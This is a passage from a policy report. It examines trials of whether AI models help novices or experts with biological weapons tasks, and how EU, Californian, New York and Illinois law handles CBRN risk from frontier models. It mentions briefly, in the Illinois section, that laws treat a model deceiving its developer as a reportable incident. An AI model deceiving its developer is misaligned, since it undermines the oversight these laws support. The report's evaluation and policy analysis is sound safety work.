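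These results are compatible with "slightly easier" but do not establish it. They also fit poorly with the roundtable's emphasis on less sophisticated people, since the students appeared to gain less than the biologists. The later British tests also cast some doubt on the claim, since models did not outscore specialists on biology questions until early 2024 and did not write workable laboratory instructions until late that year. But a model can help a beginner without matching an expert, so a small effect in 2023 remains possible.

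Neither experiment dealt with chemical weapons, so that part of the claim had even less support.

### The trial with 153 novices

That evidence concerns questions and plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

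For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that represented the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
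|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main result is far too small to be meaningful, so it does not show that AI made people worse. The cell culture result just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also got further with its unfinished work, as a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

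After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit but are also consistent with none, and a threefold gain at a typical task is unlikely.

A 1.4-fold gain per task could still matter if it accumulated, since over five independent tasks it would multiply to more than fivefold. The trial showed no sign of this, as the gain estimated from the same model for the whole core sequence was 1.3-fold. Tasks done by the same person are not independent, because someone who is good at one will often be good at the next.

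The trial's main weakness is its size. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but hardly anyone did. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. They would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to raise that chance to 80% at the same success rate.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they could not study outside the sessions or ask a more experienced friend. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a seat on the advisory board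 but no authority over the design.

The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it. The models also made mistakes that beginners could not spot. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Unlike in the British laboratory studies, participants who used the models more did not do better on cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

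### Are newer models more dangerous?

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and newer evidence suggests larger effects, though again mostly on written tasks. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable.

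This is stronger evidence of uplift than anyone had in 2023, but it concerns experts, and the company that sells the model ran the trial. It may have little bearing on novices, whose mistakes in the Boston laboratory were often ones a biologist would have caught.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and it is unclear whether one would find that AI helps them. Newer models make fewer errors and are better at interpreting photographs of an experiment, which would help a beginner who does not know what has gone wrong. In the 2025 trial, though, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, so a better model would help them only if they also learned to use it.

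## Which of the promises have become binding law?

The European Union and three American states have made parts of the voluntary promises binding. Their laws require large AI developers to deal openly with the risk that a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. California's law is already in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the EU's rules come close to the companies' promise at Seoul to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce far enough.

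The summit texts clearly influenced the wording of the EU's rules. Their influence on the American laws is much harder to show, because California's legislators were already working on the subject before the Seoul summit.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The main duties are in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to misuse them, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

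Article 55 does not mention weapons. CBRN risks appear in recital 110, which draws on the G7 code, and in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code of Practice lists CBRN among four risks that signatories must always assess. This category covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes models that "significantly" lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they could do. The G7 leaders had referred to lower barriers without that qualifier.

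For CBRN risks, a company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to:

- define measurable levels of risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached;
- test the version with the fewest safeguards, using techniques at least as good as a likely attacker's;
- bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it can find none or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe;
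- send the EU's AI Office a report before release, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test;
- proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company must improve its safeguards and assess the model again. Where necessary, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model. These duties are close to the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments. The company still chooses its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable, but it must justify those choices to a regulator and give the regulator an unredacted copy of its safety framework.

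The code may also limit the effect of Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic signed the code, and the code's rule on when a company may proceed makes no exception for companies with less careful competitors. Anthropic could argue that competitors' conduct affects which risks are acceptable, but it would have to persuade the AI Office. By December 2025, Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. It also signed the code, so it now has to give the AI Office a framework if it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU.

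Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It would still have to address biological misuse, but it would have more room to argue about which tests are necessary.

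The EU's duties apply only to general-purpose models, so they do not cover the specialised biological design tools that British officials described before Bletchley. A tool built solely to design proteins, for example, is outside them, however useful it might be to an attacker.

### How has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and restrict access to the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. When enforcement began, the Commission named CBRN incidents among the large-scale harms that developers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins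 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests to developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 instead says the 30 companies were asked about safety, and that some of them were Chinese.

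The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. Those incidents involved OpenAI's agents, not weapons.

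It is uncertain how well the Commission could check a company's biological tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The unit also has to cover hacking, manipulation and loss of control. A panel of 60 scientists advises the Commission. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have extra time to comply.

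### What do the three American laws require?

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. One way a model could contribute to such an incident is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

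New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. New York's amended RAISE Act sets the limit at 50 people, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives New York's limit as 100, which is the figure from the 2025 version of the act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
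| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessments summarised at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

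The main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They therefore do not cover a small company with a dangerous specialised model.

All three laws exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion works like a baseline for uplift. A developer can argue that an attacker could have found the same information in a library, but not that a rival's free chatbot would have provided it. This avoids a problem with some company thresholds, under which each new model can seem harmless because it is compared with the previous one.

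"Expert-level" is harder to interpret. In the Boston trial, many novices failed at practical steps that a competent technician would have found easy. A model that helped novices through those steps might make an attack much more likely without giving advice that anyone would call expert. The definition leaves unclear whether such help counts, though a court could read the phrase broadly enough to include it.

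The laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and forbids it to make materially false statements about doing so. If the framework promises to filter questions about pathogens and the developer removes the filter without changing the framework, California can seek a penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is therefore slightly too harsh in saying that SB 53 does not require developers to mitigate catastrophic risk at all. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Two months after SB 53 took effect, that rule did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

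The 2025 version of New York's act went further. According to the National Law Review, it banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", including through a chemical or biological weapon. The ban would have been the closest American equivalent to the Seoul promise to stop, but legislators removed it when they amended the act to match California's.

Illinois added the outside audit in the bill that became SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to determine independently whether the model can help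 someone make a nerve agent, so a developer with a weak biological threshold could still pass.

Incident reports will reveal less about weapons than their name suggests, because the Illinois bill generally limits "critical safety incidents" to cases of actual harm or of a model deceiving its developer. If police stopped someone who had used a chatbot to plan a toxin attack, the developer would probably not have to report it.

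The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, lists the Illinois fines and notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so members of the public cannot sue under it.

### Could Washington override the states?

Congress could override these laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation replacing them with a national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in summer 2026.

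Wilson Sonsini explains that Illinois lets a developer rely on a suitable federal standard instead of the state's requirements if that standard also matches Illinois's rules on risk assessments and independent audits. In California and New York, federal rules can replace only the incident reports. A weak federal standard would therefore leave most of these state duties in place unless Congress expressly overrode them.

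### Rules in South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea has the most comparable law, the AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. This duty does not single out chemical or biological weapons. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, but they mainly concern content, data and registration with the authorities. China's non-binding, government-backed guidance on AI safety mentions nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Britain has no equivalent statute for frontier developers, so testing there remains voluntary. Developing or producing chemical or biological weapons is a crime under British law, whatever tools a person uses.

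The 2024 American framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA came from President Biden's executive order on AI, not from a summit text.

### Did the summit texts lead to these laws?

Possible signs that a law followed from a summit text are shared wording, an explicit reference to the text, and adoption soon afterwards. The EU's rules show more of these signs than the American laws do.

| Law or code | Borrowed wording | Explicit reference | Timing |
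|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Phrases from the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration | Only to "international approaches" | Agreed in December 2023, weeks after both texts; proposed in 2021 |
| EU code of practice | An early draft resembles the Seoul commitments | To the testing network begun at Seoul | Drafting began about four months after Seoul |
| California SB 53 | Similar framework, but a different definition of harm | None in the definition of catastrophic risk | Passed 16 months after Seoul; its predecessor came before Seoul |
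| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Mostly California's | None in the definition of catastrophic risk | Final versions followed California's law |

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* states that the G7 code inspired the AI Act. The phrases that the G7 code shares with the European Commission's *Recital 110* support this for the recital's list of risks, but not for the decision to regulate. In June 2023, four months before the G7 code, the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models. Its proposal covered risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, but did not single out CBRN weapons. The EU would therefore probably have regulated these models anyway, and the G7 code helped to put weapons on the list.

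The code of practice has a closer connection to Seoul, where companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The code's first draft, as CSIS quotes it, required a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The experts drafting the code later wrote of "acceptable" risk, but kept the idea of tiers that determine what a developer must do. The AI Act also instructed them to take account of international approaches, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the work of AI safety institutes as an example. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, led one of the drafting groups.

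Even so, the experts could also follow the frameworks that three developers had published before Seoul. A group writing rules for severe AI risks in late 2024 would have studied those documents even without the summit.

The case for summit influence is weakest in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It already covered mass-casualty CBRN weapons and required developers to have safety protocols. It also used the computing threshold from Biden's executive order, which is a more likely source for the bill than the Bletchley Declaration, which did not mention weapons. The governor vetoed SB 1047 that September and commissioned an expert report. The experts concluded that evidence of CBRN risk from novices was growing, which gave legislators a domestic reason to act. MultiState's *California's New AI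 Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener built the report's findings into SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the new bill, according to the California Legislature.

New York and Illinois add little independent evidence. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's language replaced much of the original New York text, and Illinois used the same definition.

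None of the CBRN clauses in these laws or the EU code cites the BWC or the CWC. The laws may still help governments meet their treaty duties to prevent people from making these weapons, but the American definition leaves out small attacks that the treaties forbid.

The Seoul summit may have helped American legislators indirectly. Its deadline encouraged more companies to publish frameworks, and it is easier to require a practice that large companies have already accepted. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this point about developers' voluntary commitments when it argued for stronger law. But some of those commitments predate Seoul, and SB 1047 shows that California was prepared to require safety protocols before most companies had published one.
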